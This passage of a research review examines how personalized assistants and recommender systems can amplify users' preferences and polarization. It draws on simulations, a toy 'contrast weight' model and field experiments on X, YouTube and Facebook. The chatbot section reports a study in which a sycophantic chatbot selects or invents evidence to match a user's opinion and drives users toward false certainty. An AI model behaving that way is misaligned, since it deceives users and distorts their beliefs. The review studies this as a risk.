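Some methods feed users' reactions back into their profiles by design. *UPSHIFT* (2026) records how a model's internal representation of an answer changes when a user asks for a revision. It averages these changes over the user's sessions and applies the average to later answers. In a test with 40 simulated users, this brought answers on new topics closer to the users' preferences, but such a test can't show whether the adjusted answers would shift real people's preferences.

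Researchers know about these feedback loops mostly from mathematical models and simulations, usually of recommender systems. None of the published models below includes a contrast objective, so this section uses an invented example to show what one would add.

### A loop with a contrast weight

Let d be a user's deviation from the population baseline. With a contrast weight of w, the assistant's answers deviate by (1 + w)d, which is wd further than the user's own taste. Suppose the user moves a fraction k of that distance toward the answer, and the assistant then measures the new taste perfectly. After each round,

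new deviation = (1 + kw) × d

At w = 0, nothing changes because the answer already matches the user's position. At w = 1 and k = 0.05, the deviation grows by 5% each round and doubles in about 14 rounds.

People also have friends, habits and memories that draw them back to their original taste. If they move a fraction a of the way back in each round, then

new deviation = (1 + kw − a) × d + a × original deviation

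When a is larger than kw, the user's deviation settles at a / (a − kw) times its original size. Otherwise it keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale. The table uses k = 0.05 and gives the deviation as a multiple of the original.

| Contrast weight | No pull back, after 14 rounds | Pull of a = 0.1, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| w = −1 (everyone gets the average answer) | 0.49 | 0.67 |
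| w = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w = 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| w = 1.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| w = 2 | 3.80 | no limit |

Users become more alike if an assistant ignores their differences and move further apart if it amplifies them. At w = 1 with the pull, users end up at twice their original deviation, and the answers they receive are at four times that original deviation.

Recalculating the population baseline doesn't help, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. If everyone's deviation doubles, the baseline stays where it was while users move away from it on both sides. Correcting the answers once wouldn't help for long either. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) likewise argue in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that fairness measures may fail if a platform applies them only once and leaves the feedback running.

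Imperfect measurement can hide the problem at first. In the earlier example, shrinkage halved a user's measured deviation because it came from four noisy ratings, so doubling the result gives answers that match the user's taste on average. As ratings accumulate, the estimate needs less shrinkage and the same contrast weight begins to overshoot, which a developer who tests only new users would miss.

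### When exposure strengthens a taste

In this example, ordinary personalization (w = 0) is harmless because people move toward what they see, so someone who likes a few puns and gets a few puns stays the same. Several published models assume instead that enjoying something makes people want more of it, and under that assumption ordinary personalization is no longer safe.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse how a user's interest in one item changes when a recommender keeps showing it. Their simplest equation has the same form as the example:

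next interest = (1 + K) × interest + b

Here K corresponds to kw − a, and b to a times the original deviation. Interest settles if K is between −2 and 0, and grows exponentially if K is above 0. Jiang and colleagues treat K as a property of the user, so a recommender can only speed up or slow down changes that the user's psychology already allows. A contrast weight would put K partly under the developer's control.

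Nothing in their simulation pulls a user's interests back to where they started. A click changes the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. With 100 items shown five at a time, every recommender except the random one soon concentrated on the five items whose appeal grew fastest. The random one also pushed interests far from their starting point, but much more slowly.

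The best remedy was continuous random exploration combined with a steady supply of new items, so that no item had to be repeated indefinitely. This failed for recommenders that already had perfect information about the user's interests and always served the top items. It may also work poorly for assistants, because a trait such as flattery or wordplay can recur in every answer even though each answer is new.

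Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model a more realistic recommender, which represents users and items as lists of numbers and learns from each reaction. They assume that users like a favoured item slightly more than the system currently predicts, and a disfavoured item slightly less. Even after the system corrects its prediction, the user's next reaction is again slightly stronger than predicted. They prove that a user's profile stays the same in expectation only if the user has no preferences at all, and that any other profile becomes more pronounced, in expectation, with each update.

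This result follows almost directly from the assumption, which defines the user's taste relative to the system's estimate, so the two can never match. The proof also doesn't show how fast the effect occurs, and the assumed drift becomes very small for strong preferences. In simulations, making progressively smaller updates to the profile weakened the effect. An assistant could do the same by giving each new conversation less influence on a long-established profile.

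*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes that people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel. If a recommender repeats one item, the user's taste converges on it, provided they liked it at all to begin with. For example, if a user's affinity for a genre starts at 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the model's step size is 0.05, the affinity reaches 0.89 after 50 recommendations. The user now enjoys nearly everything they see, so a high satisfaction score doesn't show whether the recommender found their taste or created it.

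*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that a recommender optimized for long-run engagement has an incentive to create tastes in its users, and that systems that consider only the next reaction can still cause unwanted shifts. But Dean and Morgenstern also prove that a recommender can avoid such shifts if it knows the user's initial preferences and has varied enough content, because it can then choose a mix whose effects on those preferences nearly cancel out.

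### Users who resist or go back

Some models include forces that limit the drift. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models each new opinion as a weighted average of the user's innate opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended content. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the recommendation never changes, the user ends up 43% of the way from their innate opinion to the recommendation. A user who gradually stops clicking returns to their innate opinion, and one who clicks less only when they notice their opinion drifting can keep the drift within a chosen limit.

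This model becomes the contrast example if the recommendation is always (1 + w) times the user's current deviation. The weight on the innate opinion then corresponds to a, and the weight on the recommendation corresponds to k. With the same weights, opinions move to the end of the scale once w reaches 1.33. The reassuring result for passive users therefore depends on a fixed recommendation, whereas a contrast method changes the recommendation whenever the user's opinion changes.

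Resistance from users matters in practice. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly extreme content, while studies of real browsing suggest that people mostly find such content in other ways. Dean and Morgenstern describe boredom as a feedback loop in the opposite direction, since repetition makes similar content less appealing.

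Users can tell an assistant what they object to, which gives it better information than a click does. A user who asks for fewer puns tells the assistant which way to adjust. But if the user puts up with the puns, a system that counts a continued conversation as approval will treat them as something the user likes.

### Loops that make people more alike

The profile can become inaccurate even if the user's tastes never change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users who have fixed tastes but tend to pick items near the top of a recommended list. The recommender then treats those picks as evidence of what the users like.

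The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how many items both had chosen. They compared this overlap with what recommendations based on perfect knowledge would produce. Recommenders that trained once made users slightly too alike, and the effect faded. When recommenders retrained repeatedly on behaviour they had influenced, all except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified, without making them better off. Users who benefited least also tended to be the most homogenized.

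The cause here is a mistake about evidence, which Chaney and colleagues reduced in a preliminary test by reweighting the data. A contrast objective could counteract the convergence by rewarding whatever sets a user apart, but it would rely on the same contaminated record. If the assistant's own exaggerated answers are recorded there as signs of the user's taste, the profile could move further from the average even though the user hasn't changed.

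A large category can also make users more alike. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) simulate users with confirmation bias, who respond more favourably to items that match their existing interests. The category with the most items has more chances to appear and so to be reinforced. Tang and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety inevitable, but their proof that two users grow steadily more alike assumes that both already lean strongly enough the same way on the largest category.

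Separate groups can form when people choose whom to listen to. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 social media users who ignore posts too far from their own opinion and average the rest. These users sometimes unfollow a person they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with. When users are recommended posts that match their opinions, the network splits into like-minded clusters before opinions move far apart. Polarization comes later than with recommendations based on shared contacts, but it ends up more intense.

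That result depends on rearranging a network, and a private conversation with an assistant has no network. A network can also help keep people's opinions from splitting into clusters. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), users respond to their contacts as well as to recommendations, and a recommender that balances variety with personalization counteracts opinion clustering.

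### Loops between people and chatbots

Most of these models represent an opinion as a number and a conversation as a small change to that number. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) points out that such rules don't capture how people influence one another through language. Two models of chatbots come closer by representing what users infer from the answers they get.

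Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one language model that learns from many users and advises all of them. The users treat its advice as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence again and again. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the model's, where 1 means as much as one's own. Everyone becomes confident in the same false belief if

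number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, an echo chamber forms once λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization merely replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. By their formula, though, an echo chamber with one user requires λ₁ × λ₂ to exceed 1, so either the user or the model has to give the other's beliefs more weight than its own. A highly personalized assistant might do this. If it weights the user's beliefs at 5, the user has to weight the assistant's at only a little over 0.2.

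They also looked for the shared loop in records of real ChatGPT use. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, but in other cases it rose over time. This pattern could have other causes, including changes in who uses the model and what they use it for.

The second model shows how one user can be led to an extreme. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided about a yes-or-no question. In each of 100 rounds, the user expresses an opinion and the chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion the user just expressed.

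Some simulated users became nearly certain of the truth and others nearly certain of the falsehood, depending on which way they leaned early on. Very few reached 99% confidence in the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. Making even 10% of replies sycophantic raised the rate significantly. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still present them selectively. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly.

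Users in this model reach extreme opinions because the chatbot chooses evidence based on their latest opinion, and they take that evidence at face value or can't fully correct for the bias. This happens even though the chatbot has no plan to persuade anyone and no contrast objective. An assistant that mirrors a user's politics could meet the same conditions without saying anything false.

### How far users move, and whether they return

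To tell which of these models resembles real assistants, researchers would have to estimate k, how far an answer moves the user, and a, how strongly the user is pulled back toward their original position. Short studies can't separate the two. With w = 1 and k = 0.05 as before, a user's deviation after five rounds is 1.23 times the original if a = 0.1 and 1.25 times if a = 0.05. After 50 rounds, it is 1.92 times the original in the first case and 3.5 times in the second, and only the first is leveling off.

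In the closest experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed their relationships daily for five days with a model that remembered earlier conversations, had their answers to a survey, or had no information about them. People felt closer to the model over the five days, whichever version they used. In an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details they shared grew faster with the model that remembered earlier conversations. That would strengthen one part of the feedback loop, because the profile would gain material faster. But the study focused on attitudes toward AI and advice, and the last measurements came right after the fifth session.

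Benchmarks for personalized assistants leave out how users change in response to the assistant. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) lists changing preferences as a direction for future work. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes them, but scripts in advance when a simulated user's preference changes. It can therefore test whether an assistant detects a change, but not whether the assistant caused it.

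Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to different contrast weights for several months and measuring their tastes outside the assistant, so that its answers didn't shape the measurement. Setting w to 0 partway through would show whether those tastes return to where they started. If a is 0.1, half of the added deviation should disappear in about seven rounds. If a is 0, users' tastes will stay where they are, and switching off the contrast will only prevent further movement. The fading that Velez and colleagues saw three weeks after their social media conversations suggests some return, but it followed a single push.

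When a user's taste returns to normal, their profile has to change back too. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes how an assistant's accumulated picture of a user can take precedence over the user's current request, to a degree that varies between models. The user could then keep getting answers that suit their taste from a month ago, and each of those answers would pull them away from their normal taste again.

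## What experiments on recommender systems found about polarization

Simulations can't show how much real people's views change when a system personalizes content based on their reactions. The longest tests on people come from social media, where researchers have changed what thousands of users see, in one case for six months, and then asked about their politics. None of the recommender systems in the studies below used a contrast objective, and most were built to increase engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares and time spent.

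A recommender can affect what people see, what they choose, what they believe and how they feel about political opponents. One of these can change without the others, so people may come to dislike the other side more without changing their opinions. Researchers call this dislike affective polarization and usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They often use the difference between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party.

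### What feeds show people

X's algorithm appears to favour posts that clash with users' values, the opposite of an echo chamber, according to a study described in Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026). The researchers suspect that people argue with posts they dislike and that the algorithm counts their replies as interest. The study covered 715 American users, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), and the effect was stronger among Democrats.

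X also gave researchers an unusual chance to compare feeds with and without an algorithm. In 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed of recent posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered the rest. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts from each feed for hundreds of users.

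| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. On this measure, the gap between the two groups' feeds shrank slightly, from 47 percentage points to 45. But the algorithm also favoured activists from each user's own side, so it didn't simply make feeds more alike.

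*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an earlier audit, compared the same kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order. The algorithm's posts were more partisan and more hostile toward political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations.

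Users liked the algorithm's selection only slightly better overall (0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed (−0.18). So the algorithm was good at finding posts that people react to, but these were often not the political posts they wanted. YouGov's poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* suggests a similar gap between what people use and what they prefer. In it, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users leaned slightly toward the algorithm.

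Ranking posts by what users say they want doesn't solve the problem either. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that kept the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each user had rated highest. Its posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side. Posts hostile to the user's own side became rarer, while posts hostile to the other side stayed about as common. A feed built on stated preferences could come closer to an echo chamber than one built on engagement.

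A small change avoided this in the simulation. When a user had given several posts the same rating, the modified feed chose the ones that weren't hostile. Hostile posts became much rarer, and users didn't see more from their own side. The pool had only twenty posts, though, and the algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

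YouTube's recommendations often lead back toward ordinary content. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes an audit in which recommendations for short videos drifted from politics toward entertainment. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues analysed the transcripts of political videos and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. A contrast objective would instead push recommendations away from what most people watch.

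### What people choose

What someone watches depends on both the recommendations and their own taste. To separate the two, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used 125 viewing histories from 15 months of browsing records covering 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 93 came from people who watched many far-right videos. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random sidebar video, and one chose a random homepage video.

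On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. This is a better test than sending a bot to follow recommendations blindly, because it compares the algorithm with what the same person did. But years of earlier recommendations may have shaped that person's taste, and in this design any such influence shows up as the person's own preference. The data also come from after the large changes YouTube made to its algorithm in 2019.

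In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, however long the earlier history was. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history.

Liu and colleagues built a site that resembles YouTube, controlled its recommendations, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some participants always got two recommendations from each side of the debate, while others got three that matched the side of the video they had just watched.

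The slanted recommendations raised liberal videos' share of viewing by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. Someone choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so much of this effect may reflect the mix of videos offered. But liberals and conservatives also favored their own side, picking its videos 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance.

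On X, the algorithmic feed can lead people to follow new accounts, which then affect what they see in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one of the conservative accounts in the analysis by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Because of the new accounts they followed, the chronological feed would have shown those who switched 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched. Users who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not noticeably change whom they followed.

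### What people believe

The X experiment also changed opinions, but only in people who were new to the algorithm. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and none of the effects in the right-hand column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
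| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On average, opinions moved toward the platform's slant rather than further in the direction each user already leaned. Neither an echo chamber nor a contrast objective would produce that pattern.

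The algorithm may still have widened the gap between the two parties' policy views without changing how they felt about each other. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

Liu and colleagues found much less polarization. They scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Slanted recommendations had a clear effect on opinions in only two comparisons, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The other two experiments showed no clear effect on policy views. The researchers could detect persuasion when it happened, since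 moderates who received slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative if their first video was conservative than if it was liberal.

The fourth experiment tested what critics of YouTube call a rabbit hole, a series of videos that become more and more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to their opinions, although almost 90% said they had learned something. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing overshoot on people, because the content moves steadily beyond where it began. But it lasted for one sitting, and everyone on the same side saw the same kind of material whatever their exact views.

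The best-known earlier experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect of showing people less content from sources that shared their politics. Related experiments replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or removed political advertising. None of these experiments detectably changed political attitudes or affective polarization, even though the chronological feed greatly altered the political content people saw.

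### How people feel about their opponents

Changing the tone of a feed has had more effect on these feelings than changing whose posts appear in it. The largest and longest test is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The sample had 9,386 people, whom the researchers assigned at random to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives:

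- moving posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- doing the same while moving insults, outrage and attacks on groups down
- replacing political posts with ones that defy stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value
- adding news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

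Across all five versions, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 degrees, because people became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Effects were individually significant for only two versions, the one that also moved hostile posts down (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044).

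The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not overwhelming. It was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to examine. They found no effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account, reports that short survey questions inside the feeds showed no effect either. But all five versions had effects in the same direction, and the size is close to what an earlier experiment found.

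*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that experiment, which changed only hostile political posts. The experiment ran for ten days on X in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation. Posts with at least four made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed.

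After three days with unchanged feeds, one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group for a week. By the end, its members felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party. For a second group, the researchers inserted hostile posts that matched each participant's politics. Its members saw 23% more hostile posts than their own control group and felt 2.48 degrees colder toward the other party. Both estimates are rough, with 95% intervals that stretch from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. The changes in the feed also affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

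It makes sense that hostility matters more than agreement, since someone can read a year of posts in favour of higher taxes without learning to despise people who oppose them. Piccardi and colleagues note that merely showing people more from the other party reduced polarization in one field experiment and increased it in another. If hostility also matters more with assistants, supporting a user's politics harms relations between parties less than sneering at the opposition does.

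Milli and colleagues measured a more immediate reaction. People felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen than after reading the latest posts from accounts they followed. They gave each rating right after reading the post, so it may not reflect a lasting change. In the later experiment, X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarization over seven weeks, although it also favoured activists over news outlets.

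The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarization, but its users reported slightly worse experiences on social media (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly those who received extra news or posts that defied stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. A developer who judged these feeds only by user satisfaction would probably have rejected the news version, one of the two that most clearly reduced hostility.

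### Why the results differ

What researchers changed seems to matter more than how long the change lasted. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after one week, while the Meta experiments, which lasted up to three months, found none. Hostile posts are a more direct cause of bad feeling than the order of a feed or the politics of its sources. Short duration could still explain the weak effects in some experiments. Liu and colleagues' participants watched videos for an average of 23 minutes, too short a time to show what years of recommendations do.

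The Meta experiments also removed features that people had already used for years, which can hide a feature's effects. If Gauthier and colleagues had tested only people who were already using the algorithm, they would have concluded that it had no political effect. After the algorithm was turned off, the accounts people had followed because of it remained in their feeds, and perhaps the opinions remained too. The difference may also exist because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from those who kept the default, and the researchers could adjust only for traits they had measured.

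Changing one platform leaves most of the information a person sees unchanged. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge altered three platforms at once, but only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, which probably made its effects smaller. A meta-analysis that Stray and colleagues cite found that other attempts to reduce partisan hostility moved feeling thermometer ratings by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of these attempts were single sessions that had people's full attention, and it is unclear how long their effects last.

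Strong effects on a few people can disappear in an average. If 1% of users moved by a whole standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average shift would be 0.01 standard deviations, well below the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect. Viewing histories dominated by far-right videos are about that rare, making up 1.12% of those in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' sample. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, interest in politics or use of YouTube, but they couldn't rule out a small group of people who are easily influenced.

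Experiments on individuals also miss how ranking affects the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that writers learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers can't measure this effect, because the control group reads posts from the same writers. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms would reduce polarization more if a platform applied them to everyone, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently.

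### What carries over to assistants

None of the recommender experiments tested an assistant or a contrast objective, so the comparisons below are inferences. They mostly suggest that assistants would provoke less anger than feeds do, but that a contrast objective would make what people read more one-sided.

An engagement objective can reward posts that enrage the user, which is probably why X shows people so much they disagree with. A contrast objective would favor such posts only if they were typical of what the user wants, and it would make users' feeds differ more from one another. For example, assuming two equally large groups of users, applying the tilted distribution with w = 1 to the political posts in X's algorithmic feed would raise the conservative share from 54% to 75% for Republicans and independents and lower it from 9% to 2% for Democrats. The gap between the groups would grow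 from 45 points to 73, whereas X's own algorithm had slightly reduced it.

The version of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that favoured posts both parties would value is almost the reverse of a contrast objective, because it rewards what groups have in common. If removing common ground polarizes people, adding it should bring them together. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant, and the version that moved hostile posts down gave clearer results. An assistant that varies only its style or choice of examples between groups may therefore do little harm to how they feel about each other. An assistant could do much more harm if it picks up a group's contempt for its opponents and amplifies it as part of what makes the user different.

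Recommenders can also only show what people have already posted. Someone with unusual views soon runs out of videos that match those views exactly, and the next best match is often closer to the mainstream. An assistant can write the missing text, which makes overshoot more likely. The same ability could work against an echo chamber, because an assistant can write the civil, well-argued case for the other side that users in Milli and colleagues' study may have lacked. A contrast objective would discourage this, because answers to other people are more likely to make that case.

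The privacy of an assistant's answers probably both reduces and increases the risk of polarization. There are no likes and shares to reward hostility and teach writers to produce more of it, so affective polarization should be less of a problem than on social media. But a user who gets a one-sided answer has to notice it alone, whereas other people's replies can interrupt a one-sided feed.

Assistants may also move opinions more than feeds do when a subject comes up. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes three times as far as seven weeks on X's algorithm did. The comparison is loose, since the conversation was meant to persuade people on a single policy and the researchers measured the result immediately. But users seldom bring up politics with an assistant, whereas about half of the posts in X's feeds were political, whether or not people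 had asked for politics.

The small average effects on recommender users are least reassuring for people with rare tastes or opinions. A single contrast weight amplifies their differences most, and they are too few to influence an average much. A trial of a contrast objective would need to deliberately recruit many of them, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with heavy viewers of far-right videos. It would also need people who are new to the assistant. Switching the contrast off for long-standing users could show no effect, as switching off the feed algorithm did on X, because their saved profiles and changed opinions would remain.

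Researchers could do part of this work without putting anyone at risk by adapting the YouTube bot method. They would give several copies of an assistant the same chat history, set a different contrast weight for each, and ask them all the same questions. This would show how far the answers drift from what the user has said and how many new conversations it takes before an old opinion stops affecting the answers, though not whether the user's own views drift too.

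## Which differences an assistant should strengthen, and how far

Contrast methods rely on the assumption that what sets people apart is a good guide to what they want. Qiu and colleagues take this idea from psychology. To support the claim that people's uniqueness "shapes their preferences", they cite C. R. Snyder and Howard Fromkin's work on the need to feel different from others, and a later study of shoppers by Irmak, Vallen and Sen. None of that research involved AI assistants, and it supports a narrower claim than the one contrast methods rely on.

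### What people get from being different

*Consumers' Need for Uniqueness* (Tian, Bearden and Hunter, 2001) summarizes Snyder and Fromkin's theory that people who feel too similar to those around them experience this as a threat to their identity and try to stand out again. The need to stand out is stronger in some people than in others.

Tian and her co-authors distinguish two reasons for making unusual choices. Independent people follow their own taste and differ from others only by accident, while counterconforming people want to differ. In one of their examples, a man was sewing patches onto a leather jacket to make his own fighter pilot jacket when the film *Top Gun* made such jackets popular, and he never finished it.

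For an independent user, contrast offers nothing beyond what the whole reward provides, because what other people like has no bearing on what this user likes. For a counterconforming user, rarity is part of the reward. But people can only enjoy being different if they know what others have, and users don't see the answers an assistant gives to anyone else. Contrast therefore makes more sense for things the user will show to other people, such as a wedding speech or a logo, than for help with a tax form. Berger and Heath (2013), in *Where Consumers Diverge From Others*, found a similar pattern among shoppers, who avoided majority choices more in music and hairstyles than in backpacks and stereos.

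The shopper study that Qiu and colleagues cite, *You Like What I Like, but I Don't Like What You Like* (Irmak, Vallen and Sen, 2010), found that people with a strong need for uniqueness were less likely to use others' preferences as a guide to their own. According to the press release *Consumers* (2010), people who already have an opinion about a product don't mind if others come to share it. So learning what others like can change what someone wants, but these findings don't show that people care more about their existing differences than about what they share with others.

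The need for uniqueness also has limits. Ames and Iyengar (2004) note in *Appraising the unusual* that Snyder and Fromkin thought most people want to see themselves as only moderately unique. *The need to be unique and the innovative behavior* describes an experiment in which researchers told students how similar their survey answers were to other students'. Those told they were moderately similar were in a better mood afterwards than those told they were very similar or very different. A pure contrast objective would reward making users more different even beyond that moderate level.

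Brewer (1991), in *The Social Self*, argues that people have opposing needs to belong and to differ, and that they identify most strongly with groups that satisfy both. Chan, Berger and Van Boven (2012), in *Identifiable but Not Identical*, found that people can pursue both in one purchase, conforming to their group on features that signal identity, such as brand, and setting themselves apart on others, such as colour. An assistant that applied one contrast weight to every feature of an answer would push the user away from their group on both kinds of feature.

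Some people give up what they like to be different. MSI's *Customization and the Desire to Be Unique*, a summary of eight studies, predicts that people who see a friend's customized sneakers will design theirs to be less similar, even at the expense of their preferences. An assistant that inferred a user's preferences from those sneakers would mistake a reaction to the friend for a lasting taste.

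### Rare preferences and important ones

A preference doesn't matter more to someone just because few others share it. Suppose vegetarians score a meatless recipe 10 points above one with meat, and everyone else scores the two equally. If 5% of users are vegetarian, the average gap across all users (the population baseline) is 0.5 points, and a vegetarian deviates from it by 9.5. If 90% are vegetarian, the baseline is 9 points and the deviation is 1. A vegetarian wants the meatless recipe just as much in both cases, but a pure contrast objective gives this preference 9.5 times as much weight in the first.

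Supporters of contrast can reply that they are only correcting models that lean toward the average, and don't value rarity for its own sake. There is good evidence that models do lean this way. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had people ask their own ChatGPT accounts to recommend five cuisines. Of the 387 who got a usable answer, 378 got both Italian and Mexican food, while four got Ethiopian and one got Vietnamese.

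If a model expresses only a fraction f of a user's deviation, the contrast weight that corrects this is

w = 1/f − 1

A model that expresses 80% of the deviation needs a weight of 0.25, and one that exaggerates it by 25% needs −0.2. This is a sound argument for some amplification, and it fits the earlier experiments in which a little contrast helped. But it supports amplifying only until the model expresses the full deviation, so it can't justify maximizing the deviation. It also applies only when the model has some information about the user's taste. ChatGPT can't amplify someone's love of Ethiopian food if it doesn't know about it.

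### Which adaptations users want

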